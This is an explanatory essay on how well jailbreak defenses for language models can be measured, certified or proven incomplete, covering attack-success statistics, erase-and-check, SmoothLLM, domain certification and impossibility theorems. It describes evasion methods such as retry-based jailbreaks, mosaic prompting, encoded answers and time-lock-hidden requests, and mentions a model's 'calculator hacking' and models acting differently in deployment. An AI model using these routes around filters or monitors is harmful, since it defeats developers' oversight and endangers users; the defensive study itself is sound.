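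The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a kind of cheating called calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues had predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. A confidence interval calculated from the regenerated replies would not have reflected this error, because it came mainly from differences between the test environment and the live service. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. So even when the prompts are representative, the tested system has to match the one in use, including its tools and settings.

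They also set a threshold of about 0.003% for detecting new kinds of misbehavior, the bound that 100,000 clean conversations would give. Like any replay of old conversations, this covers ordinary use but not new jailbreaks.

Eshra and colleagues generated prompts from a mathematical formula that anyone can reproduce. This allows fair comparisons between models, but the prompts don't resemble what users or attackers write. Eshra and colleagues found that the estimated risks varied considerably with the distribution of prompts, and they warn against reading their figures as estimates of how often a problem occurs in real use.

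### Why attack success rates are often not comparable

Developers often summarize a fix by comparing attack success rates before and after it, or their own rate with another company's. Chouldechova and colleagues say such a comparison requires that both rates estimate the same kind of quantity and that each measure it accurately.

Published comparisons often fail the first condition because they count retries differently. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and an established one had 31%. But the study counted the best of 392 attempts at each request for the new method, and only one final attempt for the established one. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the difference between 89% and 31% can't show which method is better.

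Repeating a request can rival a sophisticated attack when one success in many tries is enough to count. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a high temperature and without any jailbreak. They got at least one successful answer to 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had achieved 88% on the same model. The two figures come from different graders, but they suggest that much of the reported success came from retries.

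The same 160 requests also illustrate the second condition, since many were not really harmful. One was about how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A high attack success rate on such a collection may mean only that the model answers permitted questions. A developer could also make a fix look effective by training the model to refuse these questions, which would lower the rate without preventing any harm.

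To compare a model fairly before and after a fix, the developer needs to use the same prompts, number of attempts, sampling settings and definition of success, and to check the grader on both versions. The samples also have to be large enough. If 6 of 300 attacks worked before the fix and 3 of 300 worked afterward, the success rate appears to have halved, but the two-sided intervals are 0.7% to 4.3% before and 0.2% to 2.9% after, so the fix may have had no effect.

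## What mathematical certificates can guarantee

Because a certificate rests on a proof instead of a sample, it can cover inputs that nobody has tested. After its fix, for example, the two-weight classifier blocks any request whose score, 1.1x₁ + 0.5x₂, is above 0.5. If x₁ is at least 0.5 and x₂ is at least 0, the score is at least 0.55, so the classifier blocks all of the infinitely many requests in this range.

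The proof doesn't show that the requests in this set are harmful, or that the classifier blocks harmful requests outside it. Certificates for language models have the same limits, and most also depend on assumptions that may be false.

### Exact verification of small networks

Neural networks are harder to analyze than this classifier because they are not linear. Many are built from units called ReLUs, which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once an analyst fixes which of the two cases applies to each ReLU, the network reduces to linear formulas, and standard software can check whether any input breaks a given rule. But a network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

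In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to skip most of these combinations. Their program searches for an input that breaks the rule. It lets some ReLUs have inconsistent values at first, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after several repairs have failed. Often, only about 10% of the ReLUs had to be split. If the program rules out every case without finding such an input, the rule holds for every input in the stated range.

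They tested the program on 45 networks from a prototype system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, took in five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scored five possible instructions. One rule was that a network must never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The rule applied to 42 networks, and the program proved in under eight hours that all of them obeyed it. A different rule took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. The program also found an input on which one network broke a third rule. Engineers had previously tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out failures on untested inputs.

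Katz and colleagues acknowledge that even these proofs could in principle be wrong because of rounding errors in the program's arithmetic.

They also show that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A method that solved every case of this problem in polynomial time (growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) would also give polynomial-time methods for thousands of other hard problems. No one knows whether such a method exists, which is the P versus NP question, so NP-completeness doesn't prove that verification must take exponential time. It also concerns the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

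*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which mostly process images. Extending it to language models is much harder, since they have billions of weights and more complicated units. Steve Omohundro, a leading advocate of provably safe AI, agreed in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that this kind of analysis is unlikely to be practical for transformers, the networks behind language models. Another obstacle is defining the property to verify. An engineer can define "clear of conflict" as one of five scores being the lowest, but nobody has an equally exact definition of forbidden text. Researchers have therefore mostly certified simpler things, such as a filter in front of the model or a procedure wrapped around it.

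### Erasing what the attacker added

Some automated attacks add a string of tokens, often gibberish, to a harmful request. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) defend against these attacks with a procedure called erase-and-check. It runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has erased d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure blocks the prompt.

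Suppose the filter recognizes a harmful request P, and an attacker adds up to d tokens after it. One of the shortened versions is exactly P, so the procedure blocks the prompt whatever the attacker added. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible additions of 20 tokens, and 21 runs of the filter cover them all. For harmful requests P drawn from a distribution H, the guarantee is

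E[procedure blocks P + α] ≥ E[filter flags P], for every addition α of at most d tokens.

This requires no assumption about how the attacker chose the addition. But the right-hand side is the filter's success rate on plain harmful requests, which has to be measured in a test. Llama 2, a language model used as the filter, caught 92% of 520 requests. A much smaller classifier trained for the task caught all 120 of its test requests. The certificate therefore holds for the worst-case addition, but only on average over requests. An attacker can choose requests that the filter misses, and the certificate guarantees nothing for those, such as the 8% that Llama 2 missed. The smaller classifier may also miss some, since a perfect score on 120 requests is consistent with a miss rate of up to 2.5%, at 95% confidence.

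Each shortened version also gives the filter another chance to flag a harmless prompt. When it erased up to 20 tokens from the end, the procedure blocked about 3% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 2% with the small classifier. These rates are at least 20 times the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues allowed for Anthropic's main classifiers, though the test prompts were different.

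The procedure can also cover additions elsewhere in the prompt, but it then has to check many more versions. This table shows the number of versions for a 30-token prompt when the attacker may have added up to six tokens.

| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 166 |
| Scattered anywhere | 768,212 |

In Kumar and colleagues' tests with the small classifier, checking a prompt took about 0.3 seconds when the attacker could add one block of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds when the attacker could scatter up to six tokens through the prompt. Few chatbot users would wait 28 seconds for every message. No known attack scattered its tokens this way when the paper came out, so a developer could reasonably have settled for one of the guarantees that required less computation.

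### Voting over damaged copies

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) start from the observation that gibberish additions are fragile. Changing a few of their characters usually stops the attack from working. Their system uses this in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and replace a random share of the characters in each.
2. Run the language model on every copy.
3. Have a judge label each answer as safe or jailbroken.
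4. Return one of the answers from the majority, with a tie counting as safe.

To get a guarantee, Robey and colleagues assume that the addition is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the addition's characters change and succeeds otherwise. They can then calculate the chance that random replacements stop the attack.

Take a 240-character prompt in which the attacker added the last 100 characters, and suppose that k is 6. The system replaces 24 characters in each copy, of which an average of ten fall in the added part. The chance that at least six do is

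Σ C(100, i) × C(140, 24 − i) / C(240, 24) = 0.978, summing over i from 6 to 24.

This ignores the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character. The attack therefore survives in 2.2% of copies. If the system makes ten copies, the attack has to survive in at least six to win the vote, and the chance of that is

Σ C(10, j) × 0.022ʲ × 0.978¹⁰⁻ʲ, summing over j from 6 to 10,

or about 2 in 100 million.

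The calculation is correct, but the assumption behind it isn't. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) changed more and more characters in attacks on two small open models and found that the success rate fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. For Llama 2, with k characters replaced at random, it roughly followed

attack success rate = 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

With six characters changed, this is 4.4%. The last term implies that about 1.3% of attacks keep working however many characters change, at least within the tested range.

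They replace the old assumption with a weaker one, called (k, ε)-unstable: when at least k characters of the addition have changed, the attack still works with probability at most ε. In the example, which uses their figures, ε is 0.05, so the chance that a copy gets a safe answer is at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929. The attack then wins the vote with probability at most about 2 in 100,000, which is about a thousand times the earlier figure but still small. An attacker who sent the same prompt 1,000 times would have at most about a 2% chance of success.

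This bound holds only if ε is valid for the particular attack, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from the average over many attacks. Suppose 5% of attacks survive any number of changes and the rest survive none. The average is still 5%, but an attacker with one of the durable attacks wins the vote every time, because all ten copies give jailbroken answers. An adaptive attacker would look for these durable attacks. Robey and colleagues tried an attack designed against their system, and it did no better than the ordinary version, but this result covers only one attack and is not part of the proof.

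In practice, SmoothLLM worked well against the attacks it was built for. One gibberish attack succeeded 98% of the time on the open model Vicuna and 51% of the time on Llama 2. With enough copies, SmoothLLM cut both rates to below 1%. However, the model has to run once per copy, and it processes damaged text even when the user is honest. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Changing more characters strengthens the guarantee but makes the answers worse.

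### Why these guarantees don't cover paraphrases

Both methods measure an attack by how much text it adds or how many characters it can lose and still work. These quantities have little to do with meaning. "How do I pick a lock?" is one character away from "How do I pick a sock?", which is a different question. "What's a way to open a door without its key?" means nearly the same thing as the first question but shares almost none of its text.

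Erase-and-check's guarantee holds only if the prompt still contains the original harmful request, word for word. If an attacker rewords the request, even just by changing "do" to "did" as in the past-tense jailbreak, erasing words can't restore the original. The filter may still recognize the reworded request, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will. Kumar and colleagues leave attacks that change the request itself to future work.

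SmoothLLM has a different problem with paraphrases. Language models can read text with typos, so damaging a tenth of the characters may not stop a persuasive story or role-play, which works through its meaning. Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against PAIR, an automated attack that writes prompts in ordinary language. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4.

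Certifying a larger number of character changes wouldn't solve this either. A filter that had to block everything within 40 character changes of the question about locks would block some paraphrases, but also the question about socks and a huge number of other harmless requests. A useful certificate for paraphrases would need to cover a set of prompts defined by meaning. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work on certifying text classifiers against swaps from a fixed list of synonyms, which is a step in this direction, but such a list can't cover a new role-play or a request spread over several messages. If a developer instead used a language model to decide which prompts mean the same thing, the guarantee would depend on that model's judgment.

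### Certifying the answer instead of the prompt

In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of paraphrases by limiting what the system can answer, whatever the prompt. Their method is for chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions. It pairs the main model with a small "guide" model trained only on text about the permitted subject. The guide never receives the user's prompt and only computes how probable the proposed answer is as text on that subject.

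Let L(y | x) be the probability that the main model gives answer y to prompt x, and let G(y) be the probability that the guide gives to y. The algorithm, called VALID, has the main model write an answer of N tokens and accepts it only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where k is a threshold that the developer chooses. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in all, and then declines to answer.

The guarantee follows in two steps. An answer that fails the test never reaches the user. An answer that passes has a probability of at most 2^(kN) × G(y) on each try, so over T tries

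P(system answers y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y), for every prompt x.

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for paraphrases, translations, gibberish and techniques not yet invented. Suppose an off-topic answer has 20 tokens and the guide gives it a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. With k = 5 and one try, no prompt can make the system produce that answer with a probability above 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

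Emde and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B and a guide about a fortieth of its size, trained on medical questions and answers. They used a public collection of questions and answers on other subjects for the forbidden answers. The table shows how the system's score on a medical benchmark fell as they lowered the highest probability allowed for any one of these answers. An item counted toward the score only if the main model got it right and VALID accepted the written answer.

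| Highest probability allowed for each forbidden answer | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No limit | 73.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 47.7% |

Like the threshold that Lin and colleagues used, the bound applies to each answer separately and doesn't limit the total probability of all forbidden answers. Adding up the bounds for all forbidden answers would limit that total, but there are far too many to list, so Emde and colleagues check a finite sample. They suggest a limit of about one in a billion for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. That service receives about 315 million requests a year, so the limit is strict enough for one answer but not for a set of thousands.

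The guide can also approve a bad answer, because its input doesn't include the question. In an example from the paper, a tax chatbot can correctly reply "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due. It might also give that reply to someone who asks how often to shower.

For jailbreaks, the bigger limitation is that the method needs forbidden text to look unlike permitted text. Text about tax fraud does look unlike the text a medical chatbot is meant to produce. But a guide trained on biology would probably assign a fairly high probability to a description of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and one trained on cyberdefense would have plenty of attack code in its training data. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that their guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A company with a single-purpose chatbot could get a meaningful guarantee from VALID,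 though the chatbot would refuse some legitimate questions. The developer of a general assistant has no narrow subject to train a guide on.

### The debate over guaranteed-safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should have to provide quantitative guarantees for AI systems above some level of risk. In their proposal, a world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. This is much more ambitious than the certificates above, which cover only texts, not their consequences.

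Their main argument is that tests can't rule out failures, especially when attackers may be better at finding them than the testers were. OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT's model for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI systems with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports building a theory of how AI systems fail more than it supports formal proof, since engineers made bridges safer mostly with good estimates and generous safety margins.

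A guarantee of this kind also depends on the accuracy of its world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, that lower bound is about 37% for a proof about 1,000 steps.

Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one version of it would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In a comment on Ammann's post, he adds that the approach suits closed, well-understood problems, which don't include natural language. He complains that its advocates cite closed problems when discussing feasibility, but the dangers of today's AI when discussing why the approach matters.

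Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on facts about the world that no model of manageable size includes, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but nobody can reliably read a chatbot's beliefs. They suggest replacing "harm" with substitutes that are easier to define, but developers would then have to choose a substitute that attackers can't exploit.

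Ammann, who also co-wrote the proposal, replies that a world model can be useful without being exact, as long as it never understates the danger. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Omohundro similarly argues that nobody has to define every harmful DNA sequence if synthesis machines make only sequences from a list that a safety board has approved, and a "gatekeeper" program checks each request against the list.

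A list of approved sequences seems a good answer for DNA machines, because a sequence is either on the list or not, and most laboratories could probably wait for approval of a new one. It would also limit what an attacker could do after a successful jailbreak. But a chatbot restricted to a list of approved answers would be safe and nearly useless, since most questions people ask would have no answer on the list. Even VALID, a looser version of the same idea, rejects many correct answers when the limit is strict.

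Progress in 2026 has mostly made proofs cheaper to produce. Galois reports that AI systems have helped solve long-standing mathematical problems and translated Fields Medal-winning proofs into Lean, a language that lets computers check them. It expects the same abilities to make software verification affordable outside a few specialized uses. The need for verification is also growing, because AI has become much better at finding flaws. Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined.

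The ordinary software around a language model can have an exact specification, although easier proofs still don't supply a definition of harmful text. A developer could try to prove, for example, that no answer reaches a user until the safety classifier has scored it, or that a suspended account can't send requests. These proofs would rule out ways of going around the classifier, but they wouldn't stop a jailbreak that the classifier scores as harmless.

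## Arguments that no fix can be complete

Some researchers have tried to prove that certain kinds of safeguards cannot stop every jailbreak. Four of these arguments apply to jailbreak fixes. Their conclusions mostly follow from their premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises describe real systems.

### Long prompts and rare behavior

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if training makes a behavior rare without eliminating it, a long enough prompt can bring it back. They treat the model as a mixture,

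P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P is the probability that the unprompted model gives to a text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under an ill-behaved and a well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part.

Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is 100 times as likely under the ill-behaved part as under the well-behaved one. The odds in favor of the ill-behaved part start at 1 to 1,000,000 and rise to 1 to 10,000 after one sentence, 1 to 100 after two, and 1 to 1 after three. After four sentences, the ill-behaved part has 99% of the weight, so the model continues the text much as that part would.

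The theorem scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and has three premises:

1. The weight α is above zero.
2. The ill-behaved part stays bad after every possible prompt, with an average score of at most γ, a negative number.
3. The two parts stay distinguishable. When the ill-behaved part writes a text of any length, the logarithm of P₋/P₊ for the next sentence averages more than β.

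For any ε above zero, there is then a prompt of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences

that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. In the example, β is log 100, or about 4.6, and an ε of 0.01 gives a length of 4.3, so five sentences are enough. Making the behavior another million times rarer adds only three sentences. Generating 100 answers and returning the best-behaved one adds just one.

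The first premise is hard to avoid for a model on its own, because a model gives almost every text some probability. Dropping improbable tokens doesn't help, since a successful prompt makes the tokens of a harmful answer probable. But the theorem doesn't cover a separate classifier that blocks the prompt or the answer.

The second premise is more doubtful. It requires the ill-behaved part of a model's distribution to stay bad even after a request for a cake recipe, and being able to split the distribution into two parts mathematically doesn't guarantee that. The third premise could fail if the two parts became alike as the text got longer, although Wolf and colleagues have a version that allows the difference to shrink slowly.

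Nobody can extract the well-behaved and badly behaved parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used its text as prompts for the ordinary chat version. The chat version started behaving badly within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. These tests were about traits such as agreeableness, and the theorem covers only the next sentence of the answer, while usable instructions for a weapon would need many correct sentences in a row.

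They also estimated that β was about five times higher in the chat version than in the model before safety training. They conjectured that such training makes bad behavior rarer but easier to bring back. If α fell from 1% to one in a million while β rose fivefold, the guaranteed prompt length would fall by more than half.

### Harmful material from pretraining

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue in *Mission Impossible* that models learn harmful answers in pretraining and that safety training doesn't remove them. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, which is the wording around the concept. They assume the attacker can change only the query.

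Their first theorem concerns pretraining. It measures how far the model's answers differ from those in the world it imitates, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, and with high probability,

error on harmful prompts ≤ (error on training data + ϱ) / h,

where h is the share of prompts in the training distribution that are harmful and ϱ is a term that shrinks as the data grows. If the top line is 0.001 and h is 1%, the error on harmful prompts is at most 0.1, so the model imitates harmful text well. If h is 0.01%, the limit is 10, which tells us nothing. The conclusion therefore depends on harmful material being fairly common in the data.

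The second theorem concerns the model after safety training. A prompt counts as a jailbreak if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a threshold p. Su and colleagues assume that harmful answers remain possible and that the attacker can reword the query to move the answer probabilities a distance ε toward the harmful region. The attacker then finds a jailbreak with probability at least

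1 − γₛ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))).

The probability is over the models that training might produce. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, n is the number of possible answers, and a rises with the share of those answers that is harmful. γₛ is the highest density of those models at points more than ε from the harmful region, relative to a uniform distribution over all possible sets of answer probabilities.

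Suppose 101 of 1,001 possible answers are harmful, p is 10% and ε is 0.05. Then a is about zero and Φ is about 0.94. If γₛ is 1, the attacker succeeds at least about 94% of the time. If γₛ is 18, the formula gives a negative lower bound, which any success rate would satisfy.

γₛ seems likely to be far above 18. With 1,001 answers, the probabilities can vary in 1,000 independent directions. Training that confined the models to a safe region half as wide in every direction would raise the density by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their result requires models not to be concentrated in an extremely safe area, but developers try to put them there.

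The premise about the attacker faces a similar objection, because a good fix would reduce how much rewording a prompt can change the answers. The premise that harmful answers survive is better supported. Standard safety training penalizes a model for drifting from its earlier version, so any answer the earlier version could give keeps a probability above zero, though that probability could be too small to matter.

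Su and colleagues changed this penalty so that, on harmful prompts, it compared the model's answers with the earlier version's answers to a safer prompt. The average attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one collection of requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. Even if the theorem makes some jailbreak unavoidable, developers can make jailbreaks succeed less often.

### Filters that judge meaning

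Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) make three arguments about filters in *LLM Censorship*. The first uses Rice's theorem, which holds that any property of what programs compute is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. Undecidable means that no algorithm can give the right yes-or-no answer for every program. So if a model can write any program, no filter can always tell whether its output is malware.

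For example, a program could check whole numbers one by one for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and erase the disk if it found one. A filter would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether the program would ever erase the disk.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle inputs of limited length. Even where it applies, the theorem rules out a filter that is right about every program, but not one that blocks every program it can't show to be harmless. Such a filter would miss no harmful programs, but it would also block many harmless ones.

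Their second argument does apply to texts of limited length. It has three premises: the model can encode its answer in any way the user asks, a forbidden text stays forbidden when encoded if the user can decode it, and the filter has no information about which codes the user knows. Under some code, a permitted sentence such as "The meeting is at noon" stands for a forbidden text, so the filter has to forbid it too. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so the filter must allow everything or nothing.

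A weakness of the proof is that a code that turns one short sentence into pages of instructions must already contain those instructions, so a user who has the code gains nothing from the model. General-purpose encryption avoids this problem, but its output usually looks random, and a developer could block answers that the filter can't read. The proof also assumes that the filter sees only the answer. A filter that also reads the request may notice that the user asked for an answer in code. Glukhov and colleagues reply that such a request can contain a program whose effect is hard to predict.

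The third argument is that attackers can divide a harmful task into permitted parts, which Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompting. Their example is ransomware, whose individual functions can all have legitimate uses. The attack works even against a filter with an exact list of forbidden texts, because no single answer is on the list. It assumes that nobody connects the requests and that the attacker knows how the parts fit together, though the model might supply that too. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem, using access controls and monitoring users.

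### Filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show that a fast filter can fail to recognize a harmful prompt. Its main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, G, there are an adversarial source G′, about as fast as G, and a model M′ such that prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output. If time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs much faster than M′ can tell whether a prompt came from G or G′.

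A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. In the version used in this argument, the solver starts with a number and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. Take n = 77, a starting number of 2 and ten squarings. The remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. This is the same as raising 2 to the power 1,024 and taking the remainder. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and can replace 1,024 with its remainder after dividing by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), which is 4. Since 2⁴ is 16, the maker gets the answer almost at once. With a much larger n and billions of squarings, the maker is far faster than the solver.

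In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to such a puzzle as the key. A program that generates text uses random bits to choose its words, and the attacker replaces those bits with the puzzle and the encrypted request, which look just as random. The resulting prompt reads like any other from the innocent source. The model M′ recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out, but the filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

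Each assumption is open to an objection.

| Assumption | Objection |
|---|---|
| The model looks for hidden puzzles and obeys the requests inside | Someone would have to build it this way, or training would have to produce this behavior by accident |
| The filter uses far less computing than the model | A developer can pay for a stronger filter |
| The filter sees only the prompt | Other safeguards read the model's activations or its answer |
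| Time-lock puzzles exist | Nobody has proved that they do |

The weakest part of the argument is the model it assumes. In the formal version, this model, M′, has a built-in list of harmful requests, and the hidden message selects one. Ball and colleagues admit that such a model may be contrived, but reply that contrived flaws have become real before, as when an attacker stole over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ether in 2016, and that some models have behaved differently in training and in deployment. These are good reasons to inspect models from untrusted sources, but they don't show that an ordinary model has this flaw.

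Whether the formal theorem covers a filter also depends on how much computing the filter uses relative to the model. If the model needs about t steps per token, the filter must need fewer than about t^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1 that the paper doesn't specify. Suppose t is a billion and a filter uses 1% of the model's computing, or ten million steps. The theorem covers this filter if ε is 0.9 but not if ε is 0.5, which would put the limit at about 30,000 steps.

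Two further theorems cover every filter that runs in polynomial time, including filters as strong as the model. They assume that the model either shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker uses, so the model in effect helps the attacker.

Another theorem covers filters that check answers. For any model, there is a second model whose answers are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can tell the two models' answers apart. The proof also constructs the standard of harm, under which an answer is harmful because of a puzzle hidden in it. Such an answer may resemble a business plan whose damage appears years later, but it is less like a weapon recipe, which an expert could recognize. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognize.

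### The cryptographic assumptions after autumn 2026

This last argument is the only one of the four that rests on cryptographic assumptions. AI systems produced several relevant mathematical results in autumn 2026. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Ball and colleagues assume that repeated squaring has no shortcut for someone who can't factor n and, for their other theorems, that certain kinds of encryption are secure. They don't use the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm solves 3-SAT and related problems faster, but not hard problems in general. It also isn't useful in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed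 refutation of ETH* that it still amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

A proof that P equals NP would be far more serious, because it would rule out the kinds of encryption these theorems need. Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists P versus NP among the problems that AI had not solved by early November.

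A fast way to factor large numbers would break the repeated-squaring puzzle, since anyone could then use the maker's shortcut. Rumors of such a method spread in November. According to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026), Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist whose remarks had started the rumors, rejected the claim that an AI company had a practical method. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports a real but smaller advance that left keys of 2,048 bits or more secure.

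The assumptions therefore still stand, though they are unproved. Ball and colleagues point to time-lock puzzles based on lattices, a different area of mathematics, which might replace the current ones if factoring became easy. If every such puzzle failed, the proof would no longer hold, but developers would still have to build a filter that works.

### Why "some jailbreak exists" doesn't mean "this gap can't be closed"

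There is a large difference between these two statements:

- For every system, there is some input that jailbreaks it.
- There is some input that jailbreaks every system.

At most, the theorems prove versions of the claim that every fix leaves some gap, and only for particular kinds of system. Any particular gap can still be closed, because a developer can always block a given input.

Suppose a system fails only on prompt A. The developer fixes that failure, but the next version fails only on B, and the one after that only on C. Every version has a jailbreak, but the developer has still closed the gap at A, provided that later versions keep blocking it. Likewise, a jailbreak outside the stated set S doesn't contradict a claim of worst-case closure over S, although it may matter just as much to the public as one inside S.

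If a model meets the premises of the theorems by Wolf and colleagues, its developer can't truthfully make the broader promise that no prompt will ever bring back the behavior. Officials who demand guardrails that nobody can bypass, as some did in the Fable 5 dispute, are asking for something such a developer can't guarantee.

A proof that a jailbreak exists also gives little information about how hard it is to find. If one prompt in a trillion works, an attacker who tries 1,000 random prompts a day will need about 2.7 million years on average. Real attackers search much more cleverly, and Wolf and colleagues easily found working prompts with their badly behaved copy of the model. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether an attacker can find a jailbreak with a given amount of effort, because these proofs can't establish that.

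### Defenses that the theorems leave open

Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting the length of prompts could help in theory. But their formula gives a length at which some prompt is sure to jailbreak the model, and shorter prompts may work too. To rely on a limit, the developer would also have to show how far a single sentence can shift the odds. In the example with α at one in a million, if no sentence could shift them by more than a factor of 100, a two-sentence limit would keep the ill-behaved part's weight to about 1%, but few people could do useful work with prompts that short.

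Developers can instead limit a chatbot's answers. The certificate for single-purpose chatbots bounds the probability of each forbidden answer for prompts of any length, so not every system has to fail in the way Wolf and colleagues describe.

The main theorem of Ball and colleagues doesn't cover a filter as strong as the model. They object that a developer who had such a filter could use it in place of the model, and would still have to make sure the filter itself was safe. The first objection isn't decisive, because a system that only gives verdicts may be easier to train and test than one that has to answer anything, though running it on all traffic would take a lot of compute. Anthropic's first-stage probe, which takes little compute, suggests another way around the theorem because it reads the model's activations. If a model decrypted a hidden request, the request would have to appear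 in its internal computations, where a probe might detect it.

Monitoring over time gives the developer more chances to detect an attack. If an attack takes 1,000 attempts and each has an independent 1% chance of alerting the developer, the attacker has only about a 0.004% chance of finishing unnoticed. Real attempts are less independent, and attackers can spread them over many accounts. Monitoring also weakens the time-lock argument, because a time-lock puzzle only delays a reader. A filter that must respond in a fraction of a second can't solve the puzzle, but an investigator who knows what to look for could solve it later from stored traffic. The developer could then ban the attacker or develop a new fix, though not in time to stop the first answer.

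Developers can also try to weaken the premises of the first two arguments by removing dangerous material from the training data. As α approaches zero, the prompt length in Wolf and colleagues' guarantee grows without limit. If harmful prompts are rare enough in the data, Su and colleagues' pretraining theorem guarantees nothing.

Neither result proves that a model trained this way would be safe. The model might derive dangerous facts from ordinary science, or an attacker might put the missing material in the prompt. Removal also does little against mosaic prompting, because the individual pieces of information are harmless and would stay in the data. It would be especially harmful in cybersecurity, because a model trained without information about how attacks work is much less useful to defenders.

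## What red-teaming can establish

Someone has to try jailbreaking a system after a fix to learn how much effort it takes. Red-teamers do this, either for the developer or independently. They use each answer to decide what to try next, so their attempts resemble real attacks more than a random sampling test does. Adapting in this way also makes their results harder to interpret when they find nothing.

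### Why a failed search proves so little

A single working jailbreak disproves the claim that nobody with the tester's resources can find one, even if many earlier attempts failed. A failed search shows only that those particular testers found no jailbreak with the skills, access and time they had.

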